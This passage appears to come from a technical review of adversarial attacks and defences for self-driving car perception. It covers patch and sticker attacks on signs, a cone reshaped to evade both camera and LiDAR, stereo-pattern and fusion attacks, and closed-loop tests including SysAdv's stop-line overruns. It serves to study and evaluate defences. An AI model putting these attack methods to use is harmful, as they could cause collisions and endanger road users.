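The radius is too small to cover stickers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$, $P_a = 0.9$ and $P_b = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, alters each colour value by about 0.4 of a brightness level. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which exceeds the radius. A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels that changes each of its 75 colour values by half the range makes a change of size 4.3.

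### From a certified label to certified steering

Yang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covered the car's motion as well as the label. In their system, a network classifies the weather or the road surface from images of the road. A table converts the label into a range for the tyres' cornering stiffness, a measure of how much sideways force they produce when the car steers. The controller uses this range to choose its steering settings and the highest safe speed.

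Some errors are harmless in driving. A car that mistakes rain for snow drives too slowly, but one that mistakes snow for sunshine may leave its lane. Yang and colleagues therefore define a safe set of labels for each true label, and let $P_b$ be the probability of the most likely label outside that set. Suppose the classifier labels noisy copies of a rainy scene "light rain" with probability 0.6, "heavy rain" with probability 0.35 and "sunny" with probability 0.05. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the ordinary radius is 0.16, but it grows to 0.47 if "heavy rain" counts as safe.

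They then combine this with a theorem that the controller keeps the car's deviation from its lane within bounds as long as the range it receives contains the true stiffness. But reading a sunny road as snowy counts as safe, even though the table gives 20,000 to 40,000 newtons per radian for snow and 80,000 to 120,000 for sunshine, so the range the controller receives doesn't contain the true value. The car would probably just drive more slowly, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover this case.

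In tests with images from the CARLA simulator, an attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 98.6 per cent to zero and raised a measure of instability, which is 0 for a stable car, to 200. Smoothing with the best noise level lowered the instability to 6.4. On two sets of real road images, smoothing lowered it from 37.5 to 19.0 and from 61.5 to 6.8. The reported radii within which the label stays unchanged ranged from 0.55 to 2.26, depending on the noise and the images.

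Another version of the system avoids the gap by predicting the stiffness directly as a number. It takes the median prediction over the noisy copies. An attack of size $\epsilon$ can move this median no further than the $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ percentiles of the original predictions. If $\epsilon$ equals $\sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The controller receives the interval between them, widened by the largest error that the median makes on clean images. A larger $\epsilon$ widens the interval, which makes the car drive more slowly and, in the extreme case, stop.

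With this version, instability under attack fell from 200 to 0 on all three sets of images. But even without an attack, the car drove at little more than half the speed it reached with the version that uses labels.

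## Do more frames and more sensors catch the error?

A certificate covers a single image, but a car films the same object many times and often also measures it with LiDAR or radar. Comparing these observations exposes most attacks that make a camera system mistake a car for a person. It helps much less with traffic signs, because they stand still whatever they display and only a camera can read their lettering. Some attackers can also corrupt several observations at once, even with a single object.

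### A person who moves like a car

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether an object's label matches its movement. For each object, the tracker supplies a class $c$ and a sequence of boxes $B = (b_1, \dots, b_N)$, where $b_i$ gives the box's centre, width and height in one frame. A small recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, predicts a class $c'$ from the boxes alone. If $c' \ne c$, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

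A pedestrian's box is usually tall and thin and lies near the edge of the frame, while the box around the car ahead is wider and stays near the centre. PercepGuard doesn't use the pixels, so it doesn't matter whether the wrong label came from a sticker, a screen or a projector. It needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second.

The detector raised a false alarm for about 5 per cent of objects in real driving videos and 8 per cent in the CARLA simulator. At the 5 per cent rate, a car that tracks ten new objects a minute would have about 30 false alarms an hour. Man and colleagues therefore recommend sending the planner a warning instead of telling it to ignore the object.

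In the main test, a patch made the detector label a car as a person, which could make the car behind brake hard on a motorway. PercepGuard detected at least 99.6 per cent of these errors when the attacker did not account for PercepGuard. An adaptive attacker also tries to change the shape and position of the detector's boxes. The table shows how often PercepGuard detected successful misclassifications by adaptive attackers, in images of 416 by 416 pixels.

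| Test data | Information used | What the attacker alters | Detected, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos | Boxes | Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | 98.7 |
| Real videos | Boxes | Patch of 40 × 40 pixels | 90.3 |
| Real videos | Boxes | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 85.7 |
| Real videos | Boxes | Light over more than half the image | 42.4 |
| Simulator | Boxes and speeds | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 99.4 |
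| Simulator | Boxes and speeds | The same patch and LiDAR | 97.9 |
| Simulator | Boxes and speeds | The same patch and the car's speed sensor | 85.3 |
| Simulator | Boxes and speeds | The same patch and both sensors | 72.7 |

Adding the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to it makes the check harder to evade, because an object that stays ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h cannot be a pedestrian. Man and colleagues credit the speeds with raising detection from 86 to 99 per cent, but the lower figure comes from real videos and the higher one from the simulator, so part of the gain may be due to the change of data.

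An attacker who controls all the inputs does better against the version that uses speeds than an attacker who controls only the camera does against the version that doesn't. Extra information therefore helps only if the attacker can't falsify it too. The figure for projected light may be too high. The paper reports that 88.1 per cent of those attacks changed the label and that 62.7 per cent also escaped detection, which would mean PercepGuard caught only about 29 per cent of the changed labels.

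In road tests, the team mounted a 40-inch screen on the vehicle ahead or projected images onto it. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The optimised patches in these trials corresponded to the smallest size in the table. Man and colleagues estimate that the largest size would need a 120-inch screen costing about $40,000. A printed sheet would be far cheaper but couldn't change from frame to frame. Either the screen or the sheet would hide the entire back of most cars.

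### What a track cannot reveal

A hiding attack leaves PercepGuard with nothing to check, because an undetected object has no track. A tracker can help only if the car detected the object earlier, as in AdROD's on-demand mode.

Movement also can't distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, since both stand still and have similar bounding boxes. PercepGuard can flag a stop sign displayed on the back of a moving van, but not one on a roadside poster, which stays as still as a real sign. For signs, Man and colleagues point to a different check, by Gürel and colleagues, which compares a sign's label with its colour, text and shape. For instance, stop signs are octagonal, so a network that labels an octagonal sign as a speed limit has probably made a mistake.

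Other teams have obtained weaker results with PercepGuard. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it on their own attacks. It detected 95.9 per cent of them but had a false-alarm rate of 23.3 per cent. Physical attacks often fail in some frames, so the object seemed to jump, and PercepGuard misclassified some cyclists as vehicles. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences. This score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

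*FlyTrap* (2025) describes a stronger adaptive attack, a physical one against systems that follow a target by camera. The attack makes the false bounding boxes form a plausible sequence. PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 2.8 per cent of cases, less often than it does for ordinary objects.

Attackers can also cause errors without changing an object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts bounding boxes slightly so that the car mispredicts where another vehicle will go. PercepGuard detected 4 of 400 attacked scenes. It was designed to find wrong labels, so the low detection rate reflects its scope more than a failure of the method.

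*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) shows that a fixed patch can produce believable false motion, which Man and colleagues expected to be difficult. The camouflage doesn't move or change, but its effect on the detector varies with the viewing angle. As the car passes, the estimated 3D box drifts smoothly, and the planner brakes for a movement that isn't happening. A check for sudden jumps would have little to detect.

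### Size, texture and surroundings

PhySense makes evasion harder by checking more properties. It estimates each object's size in three dimensions, analyses its texture in eight small regions, and classifies its behaviour from its position, speed and acceleration. It also applies rules about interactions, such as one car following another. A conditional random field, a model that labels connected objects jointly, then chooses the labels $y$ with the lowest total

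$$E(y) = \sum_i \psi_i(y_i) + \sum_{i,j} \psi_{ij}(y_i, y_j)$$

The first sum measures how badly each label fits the object's own size, texture and behaviour. The second measures how badly each pair of labels fits the way the two objects interact. PhySense learns how much weight to give each property for each class, and raises an alarm if its label differs from the detector's.

In tests on two driving datasets and data from the CARLA simulator, PhySense detected more than 99.6 per cent of misclassifications and supplied the right label for over 98 per cent. It raised false alarms on about 5 per cent of objects in two of the three datasets and none in the third. On the powerful desktop computer used in the test, it took 0.037 seconds per input on average, fast enough for 20 frames a second.

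When PhySense ran without size, the share of labels it corrected fell from 98.3 to 70.2 per cent, while removing any other property lowered it to between 83 and 89 per cent. Size probably matters most because a printed pattern can change an object's apparent texture far more easily than its size.

Yu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks. In the most successful, 12 per cent of the patterns got past PhySense at least once. Some parts of PhySense have no usable gradient, so the attacker had to use a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines patterns by trial and error. Yu and colleagues accept that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better. As with the patch filters, a difficult search doesn't prove that no effective pattern exists. The tests covered bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, but not signs.

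*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) instead checks an object's parts, such as the pose of a person's body. The paper reports that adaptive attacks need changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers.

Similar checks exist for LiDAR. The system in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses the earlier motion of objects to predict where they should be, then compares the prediction with the current detections. It detected false cars with a 98 per cent success rate and 91 per cent recall, and ran 41 times a second. The paper leaves smaller objects to future work.

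### Early and late fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on automated vehicles, distinguish two main kinds. Early fusion combines the data before the system decides what is there:

$$F = \big[\phi_{\text{img}}(I);\; \phi_{\text{pc}}(T \cdot P)\big]$$

$I$ is the camera image, $P$ is the set of points that LiDAR measures, and $T$ is the conversion from the LiDAR's position to the camera's. The functions $\phi$ extract features from the image and the points, and one network detects objects from the combined list $F$. Many recent detectors work this way because it is more accurate.

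In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system merges the results. It treats a LiDAR box $b_L$ and a camera box $b_C$ as the same object if they overlap enough once it has projected the LiDAR box into the image:

$$\text{IoU}\big(\text{Proj}(b_L),\, b_C\big) > \tau$$

IoU is the overlap measure used in average precision. Simple rules can then decide what happens if only one sensor reports an object.

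### When errors multiply

The argument for fusion as a defence depends on the sensors failing independently. If an attack fools the camera with probability $p$ and LiDAR independently errs with probability $q$, both are wrong with probability $pq$. For example, if a patch makes the camera miss a pedestrian in 80 per cent of frames and LiDAR independently misses the pedestrian in 5 per cent, both miss in only 4 per cent.

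A car gets this benefit against hiding attacks if it accepts any object that either sensor reports. But that rule also lets an appearing attack succeed by fooling only one sensor, so a false object gets through with probability $p + q - pq$, or 81 per cent with the same numbers. If the car requires both sensors to agree, false objects get through in 4 per cent of frames, but hiding attacks succeed in 81 per cent. With two sensors, no fixed rule reduces both kinds of error.

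A vote among three sensors can reduce both missed and false detections. If camera, LiDAR and radar each detect objects separately and two must agree, no attack on the camera alone can hide an object that LiDAR and radar both detect, or create one that neither detects. If LiDAR and radar are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever happens to the camera. Voting only works for properties that all three sensors can detect. LiDAR can locate a sign and perhaps measure its outline, but only the camera can read "30" or "80" on it.

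The sensors do fail in different ways, which is what makes independence plausible. A pattern that misleads a camera usually leaves LiDAR unaffected, because LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time until the pulse returns. An attacker can instead fire a laser at the sensor. A false pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds later than a real reflection would places a point 10 metres too far away. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, review 19 physical attacks on LiDAR, including such false pulses, reflective objects and specially shaped ones. Several newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which makes false ones harder to synchronise. Radar copes better with fog and rain but has a coarser resolution, and attackers can mislead it with radio signals.

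A false LiDAR object can also match a genuine camera detection, as in the "frustum attack" by Hallyburton and colleagues, which Khan and colleagues describe. A box in a camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance, so LiDAR points anywhere along that line of sight fall inside the box. An attacker can therefore place false points nearer or farther away than a real car and still pass the overlap test.

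### One object that both sensors miss

More generally, the probability that both sensors are wrong is

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p \cdot \Pr(\text{LiDAR wrong} \mid \text{camera wrong})$$

The second factor equals $q$ only if the errors are independent. It can be close to 1 if the same cause makes both sensors fail.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed a traffic cone that causes errors in both camera and LiDAR detection. They altered the cone's shape because shape affects both the image and the laser reflections, whereas a sticker changes only an object's colours. Starting from a digital model of a normal cone 1 metre high, they moved points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction. At each step, they simulated the image and the LiDAR points, then adjusted the shape to make both detectors less likely to report the cone. The result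 looks like a slightly worn cone.

The test used late-fusion systems from Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, and counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the cone, since no rule for merging their results could then recover it. At 7 metres, the attack succeeded in all 100 test scenes. Random dents of about the same average size worked in only 8 per cent, so damage alone does not explain the result. A version optimised for different distances worked in more than 95 per cent of cases between 5 and 35 metres.

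The team then ran Apollo in a driving simulator at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs that used it, and stopped in all 100 runs with a normal cone. An attacker could fill such a cone with granite or metal to make the collision more dangerous.

There is less evidence from physical tests. In one with a LiDAR on a real car, the detector found an altered cube, 75 centimetres wide, in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box in 84 of 99. The only physical test with both sensors placed a cone, printed at about one seventh of full size, on a miniature road. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions.

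Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the networks, but the objects also worked against other combinations of detectors about 75 per cent of the time. The most effective defence they tried, smoothing the data with a median filter, lowered the success rate only to 66 per cent. They did not adapt the attack to the filter, and an adapted attack may succeed more often. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions, but did not test either.

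### How one sensor can mislead the whole network

Attackers can exploit a different weakness in early fusion without changing the LiDAR data. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) attacked six camera–LiDAR networks with printed patterns meant only for the camera. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that such an attack could work on one network.

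When the patch was on the target object, the average confidence for that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156, although LiDAR still measured the object correctly. The network computes one score from the combined features, so corrupted camera features can outweigh good LiDAR features. Ordinary training does not require the network to detect objects from LiDAR alone. Fusion helped only a little, as confidence fell by 79 per cent in the fusion networks and by 90 per cent in a comparable camera-only network.

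Cheng and colleagues also looked for the parts of the image where a change does the most damage. They optimised a pattern together with a mask that sets the pattern's strength at each place, and penalised large masks so that only the most damaging places remained. These places lay mainly on the objects in four of the fusion networks and were spread over the whole scene in the other two.

The location of a network's weak points predicted whether it was vulnerable to a patch on the road. In the two networks with weak points everywhere, the patch cut mean average precision from 82.4 to 35.3 per cent and from 88.6 to 55.3 per cent, because nearby cars and pedestrians disappeared from the output. The other four were almost unaffected. The design of the fusion network therefore strongly affects its vulnerability to a patch on the road, though none of the six resisted a patch on the object.

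For a physical test, the team photographed pedestrians with a printed patch and combined the photographs with LiDAR data from similar recorded scenes. Confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217. None of these attacks would have affected a separate LiDAR detector, because the LiDAR data were unaltered. A car could run such a detector alongside the fusion network and slow down for anything that only the LiDAR detector finds, but this would cause more false alarms.

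### Two cameras, one pattern

Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side to measure distance. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one at nearly the same position. If the shift is $d$ pixels, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ the space between the cameras. To find $d$, the system compares each small area in the left image with areas in the right image and picks the best match.

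Repeated patterns make several matches equally good. As *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, if a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, the mismatch $C$ at a point $x$ satisfies

$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for any whole number $n$. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 30 centimetres apart. An object 20 metres away has a shift of 15 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 10 and 20 pixels match just as well, and these correspond to 30 and 15 metres.

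The second camera is not an independent check here, because the same pattern appears in both images. In tests described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. Fences and other objects with repeating patterns can cause the same error without an attacker.

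The Florida team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. *DepthVanish* suggests that simple repetition does not always work, since a plain repeated patch 7 metres away was still measured at 7.1 metres. The patch's designers had to optimise its structure to mislead the network. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) uses a texture that covers an object and blends it into the background in the depth measurements. In a complete driving system, this led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

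For conventional algorithms, the Florida team's defence recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. The team also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns, and tested the approach in simulation and on a real vehicle. This addresses the cause of the error, whereas training on more striped images might protect only against the stripes in the training set. The university's announcement gives no error rates, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

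### A cheap sticker and a well-equipped attacker

Extra sensors offer little protection against a sticker on a stop sign, because only the camera can read the sign. Extra frames help if the sticker stops working while the car is still far enough away to brake. If it works throughout the approach, the car needs other evidence, such as the sign's shape or a map.

Redundancy is much more valuable against a printed patch on a car or a pedestrian. The patch leaves LiDAR and radar almost unaffected, so a self-driving car that brakes for an object that either detects is likely to stop. This protection depends on keeping the detectors separate. An early-fusion network can lose it, even though it has the same sensors and usually scores better in ordinary tests.

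A well-equipped attacker can remove much of this advantage. Making the altered cone requires knowledge of similar networks and, at full size, an industrial 3D printer, but the attack needs no roadside electronics or synchronisation. Adding a third sensor should make it harder to find a shape that fools them all, though radar also responds to an object's shape. In a digital simulation, Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR pulses, and made both sensors detect a nonexistent object with high confidence. Only a few of the 48 studies they reviewed test attacks on fusion, so the lack of a published attack on a particular combination of sensors is weak evidence that it is safe.

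## How often do attacks succeed on cars on sale and in closed-loop tests?

Published attacks that hide signs mostly fail on cars on sale, but a newer attack that makes false signs appear fooled two production cars on almost every drive. In a study of four car models, only 2 of 30 attempts to hide a sign worked. This is likely in part because many cars remember a sign once they have recognised it, which makes it easier to plant a false sign than to hide a real one. In closed-loop tests, where the network's outputs steer a simulated car, the share of frames in which an attack succeeds is a poor guide to what the car does.

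### Thirty attempts on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested cars whose sign-recognition systems made up at least 33.2 per cent of such systems sold in the United States in 2023. They do not say which result belongs to which car model. They applied three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, to stop signs and 25 mph signs, and optimised the attack patterns on two substitute networks, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

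Combining three attacks with two substitute networks gave six patterns for each sign. Not every car recognises both signs, so there were five pairings of car and sign, or 30 combinations with the patterns. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both were against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. In the original papers, the average was 51.6 per cent when patterns made on one network were tried on another.

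Of those two rates, the one in the original papers is the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, whereas the one from tests on real cars is the share of whole drives. A pattern that fools the classifier in most frames can still fail on every drive.

The low speed also made the attack harder. At 5 mph, a camera that takes 20 frames a second gets about 270 frames over 30 metres, compared with 45 at 30 mph, so the car had six times as many chances to recognise the sign. Three runs are also too few to be conclusive, since an attack that works on one drive in three would fail three times in a row 30 per cent of the time. None of the patterns was adapted to the car, so the result is weak evidence of how well an attack would work if the attacker had extracted a copy of the car's network.

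### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why the attacks failed, the team tested how long each car keeps a sign in memory. They showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and checked whether the car still reported it. Three of the four cars still reported the sign after 60 seconds and dropped it only once they had passed its position.

Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the memory ends at a place rather than after a fixed time. Ordinary trackers drop objects much sooner. Apollo's does so after six missed frames, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second.

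A car with such a memory needs to recognise a sign only once, so a sticker must work throughout the car's approach. This probably explains some of the 28 failures, but not all, because the one car without the memory resisted all six patterns, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Patterns made on a substitute network may also work poorly on the networks in these cars.

### Hiding a sign and inventing one

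The memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Suppose there are $n$ moments at which the car could recognise a sign, and the attack works at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole encounter are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

A hiding attack has to work at every moment of an encounter, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Over ten moments, a hiding attack with a success rate of 0.9 at each moment succeeds in $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent, of encounters. An appearing attack with a success rate of only 0.1 at each moment succeeds in $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, which is nearly twice as often.

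For the same set of $p_i$, a hiding attack is never more likely to succeed than an appearing attack, because the product of the $p_i$ is at most the smallest of them, while the chance of at least one success is at least the largest. Wang, Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind and used it to re-examine published attacks. They found that success rates for hiding and appearing attacks can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more, and that the usual rate per frame can be wrong by about 50 points. Some conclusions of earlier papers no longer hold under the new measures.

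Successive real frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. If all ten moments succeed or fail together, the hiding attack works in 90 per cent of encounters and the appearing attack in 10 per cent. If the ten moments behave like two independent groups of five, the figures are 81 and 19 per cent. The true figures for a given road lie somewhere between those for independent and fully dependent frames, and nobody can work them out from an average over frames.

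The distance at which an attack fails also matters. A sticker that works perfectly except between 10 and 15 metres has a high average success rate, but a car that remembers signs it has already detected will recognise the sign on every approach. Whether it does so in time to stop depends on its speed.

### A false sign on production cars

DiffSign, the appearing attack that Ma and colleagues published in November 2025, is more likely to succeed against a car that remembers the signs it detects. At night, its false stop sign fooled a detector in only 47.8 per cent of frames. If one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign, the car would remember it 99.8 per cent of the time over ten independent moments. A hiding attack with the same rate per frame would have to succeed at all ten moments, which would happen about once in 1,600 encounters.

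The test on production cars used a false 5 km/h limit and, on one car, a false warning of children crossing. The team put the poster straight ahead or to one side and drove past it ten times in each position. After each run, they moved the car away until it no longer retained the sign. Someone in the back seat watched the dashboard during the runs, so the 97 per cent success rate describes what the dashboard displayed and does not show that a car would have braked.

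Memory explains at most part of the difference between 97 and 6.67 per cent, because DiffSign also transfers much better from one network to another. In digital tests on eight detectors, it worked an average of 82.7 per cent of the time. The appearing version of SIB worked 98.6 per cent of the time on the network it was made for, but less than 5 per cent on most of the others.

In a driving simulator, the car stopped for DiffSign's false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for those of two older attacks, SIB and NDD. The detector recognised the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect the car's driving. A single recognition is therefore enough for an attack to succeed only if it comes early and the car acts on it.

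Patch filters did not stop DiffSign, which still succeeded 83 per cent of the time against NAPGuard, 58 per cent against SAC and 44 per cent against NutNet. NutNet also cut the detection of real signs to 4 per cent. If a car remembers the signs it detects, even a 44 per cent success rate at each of ten independent moments would make it register a false sign 99.7 per cent of the time. A defence against appearing attacks therefore has to make the success rate per frame very low before it helps such a car.

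Ma and colleagues suggest making networks rely more on lettering. When they generated stop-sign images without the text, people recognised a stop sign in 19 per cent of them, and the detector did in 82 per cent. If the network required the word, an attacker would have to include it, and people would be more likely to notice the fake. Nobody has yet shown that such a network resists an attacker who knows about it, and some patterns with distorted text have already got past ContraNet, a defence that compares an image's meaning with its label.

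### What happens at the stop line

SysAdv shows how an attacker can overcome the difficulty of hiding a sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues first tested five pairings of an older attack with a detector. They printed full-size stop signs with the patches, placed them beside a road and filmed them along the direction of travel. They measured how often each detector missed the signs in nine distance ranges between 45 and 4 metres. In the simulator, they deleted the sign from each frame with the measured probability, while a standard tracker, planner and controller drove the car at 25 to 35 mph.

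The older attacks succeeded in 5 to 71 per cent of frames, but the car never ran past the stop line. It had always started tracking the sign before it reached its minimum braking distance. With SIB on YOLO v3, for example, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake.

Some of the per-frame success rates also overstated the attacks' effect. RP2 had a success rate of 71.2 per cent on YOLO v2, but that detector could not find even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. Counted the same way, an unaltered sign would have scored 66.4 per cent, so the patch added only about 5 points. Eykholt and colleagues avoided this error in their sticker tests by counting only views in which the classifier read the clean sign correctly.

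SysAdv makes two changes to the way attackers optimise a patch. The first concerns the sizes at which the sign appears. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ covers $s = fL/D$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size $s$ is proportional to

$$\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right| = \frac{fL}{s^2}$$

An approaching car gets many frames in which the sign looks small and few in which it looks large. The first change is to train the attack on sizes in those proportions, whereas earlier attacks were trained equally on all sizes. The second is to leave out distances at which it is too late to brake or the detector could not find the sign even without an attack. On average, the first change alone made the car overrun the stop line in about 20 per cent of runs, the second alone in 28 per cent, and both together in about 70 per cent.

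The table shows the effect on FTE with YOLO v5, in per cent. Each overrun rate comes from ten runs, and the runs at 25 mph required a smoother version of the new patch.

| Measure | Original FTE | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|
| Success per frame, all distances | 41.0 | 62.3 |
| Success per frame, distances that matter for braking | 26.6 | 57.4 |
| Overruns at 25 mph | 0 | 10 |
| Overruns at 30 mph | 0 | 80 |
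| Overruns at 35 mph | 0 | 100 |

Raising the attack's per-frame success rate by 21 points took the car from always stopping to never stopping at 35 mph. The threshold can also help the defender. AdROD's simulated car stopped every time at up to 35 km/h, although its detector still missed the sign in some frames.

Giving the tracker a longer memory did not help against SysAdv. The car overran the line in 90 to 100 per cent of runs, whether the tracker dropped an object after 5, 6 or 40 missed frames. The patch prevented the tracker from registering the sign in time, so it had no record of the sign to keep. Spatial memorisation would fail for the same reason.

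How hard the car braked made more difference, at least against the older patch. At 35 mph, a car that braked at 6 m/s² never overran the line. At 3.4 m/s², it overran in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50 per cent with Autoware's. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs about 20 metres to stop at the higher rate and 36 metres at the lower. Harder braking therefore gives the detector another 16 metres to find the sign, but it also increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

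Older attacks failed at stop signs, but in the same simulator the car hit a pedestrian wearing a shirt with a published adversarial pattern in 47 per cent of runs on average. With a SysAdv version of the shirt, it did so in 82 per cent. Wang, Luo and colleagues give no collision rate for an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions may have happened because the detector was poor at finding distant pedestrians.

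All these simulations treat each frame as a separate random draw. On a real road, errors persist over many consecutive frames, so the car would recognise the sign early on some approaches and not at all on others. Overrun rates would then change less abruptly with speed.

### When detection scores and safety come apart

Average precision can be even more misleading than success per frame. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) attacked two detectors that use a pair of cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. For each of 600 recorded KITTI scenes, a planner used the detections to plan a path for keeping or changing lane, and the team checked whether the path would lead to a collision.

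Their main measure was the share of scenes with a path that avoids collision:

$$S = P\,(1 - C)$$

Here $P$ is the share of scenes in which the planner finds any path, and $C$ is the share of those paths that lead to a collision.

Faint noise over the whole image made detection much less accurate but hardly affected the driving. One step of the attack cut the average precision of one detector, DSGN, from 70.9 to 22.0 per cent on the easiest objects, and three steps cut it almost to zero. The share of safe paths for staying in lane was 95.8 per cent both before the attack and after three steps. For a change to the right-hand lane, it fell only from 83.0 to 81.5 per cent.

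A small patch had the opposite effect on the other detector, Stereo R-CNN. Its average precision fell only from 56.5 to 47.8 per cent, but the share of safe paths for lane keeping fell from 95.3 to 54.7 per cent.

The difference comes from where the false objects appeared. Noise produced many, nearly all at the roadside, where the car would not drive, while the patch produced only a few, some of which blocked the lane. Zhang, Lou and colleagues thought that the varied texture of the roadside made false objects easier to create there than on plain asphalt. To test this, they replaced the roadside in an attacked image with road surface, and the false objects disappeared. The scoring rule may also have contributed. It required 70 per cent overlap, so a box that the noise had shifted slightly counted as a miss even if the car would still have avoided the object.

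"Unsafe" in this study mostly means that the planner found no path, in which case the car would presumably brake. With the patch, the planner found a path in only 57.5 per cent of scenes, down from 96.4 per cent, while collisions rose from about 1 to 3 per cent of all scenes. The test also stopped after one planned path, so it did not include a second view of the false object from closer up.

The same patch attack hardly affected driving with DSGN. Zhang, Lou and colleagues attribute this to a part of DSGN's network that combines information from areas of several sizes. The patch's influence spread across Stereo R-CNN's internal signals, but in DSGN it shrank again at that part. The team did not test whether DSGN would lose its resistance without that part.

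Lane detection has the same problem. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) found that the usual accuracy scores did not reflect how well a car would stay in its lane under attack, and proposed measuring the sideways deviation instead. *LSM* (2024) found a similar mismatch even without an attacker. One detector with a recall of about 0.90 gave completely unsafe output in some frames, while others with low scores were safe.

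The rest of the system can also make an error worse by how it handles a weak detection. *WIP*, a 2021 work-in-progress paper by Liang, Jiao and colleagues, traced how a patch on the road pushed a simulated car running OpenPilot more than a metre sideways. OpenPilot steers by a weighted mix of the lane lines and a path that its network predicts directly. Near the patch, confidence in the lane lines dropped, a signal that Jiao and colleagues use as an alarm. OpenPilot then relied more on the predicted path, but the patch had bent that path too, because the network predicts it from the same image.

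### An error has to last

The newest closed-loop tests use models that drive directly from camera images. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make one such model, SimLingo, stop for a false stop sign on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA simulator. They hid the false sign in a picture of a red camellia. Either one pedestrian wore the whole picture, or two wore half each and lined up so that the halves joined in the camera's view.

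A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, although SimLingo reported more stop signs than usual. Two pedestrians standing still never stopped it either. When the two walked alongside the slow-moving car, which kept the picture in view for longer, the car stopped in five of ten runs.

The experiment supports the idea that an error has to last, but it provides little evidence about the optimised pattern. A moving pair of pedestrians with an ordinary picture of a camellia stopped the car in three of ten runs, and a pair in plain shirts did so in one. With so few runs, the difference between those three stops and the optimised pattern's five could easily be chance. SimLingo also reported more stop signs per pedestrian with the ordinary flower than with the attack. Most of the effect may come from a red, roundish picture that moves with the car, which an attacker could make without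 knowing anything about neural networks.

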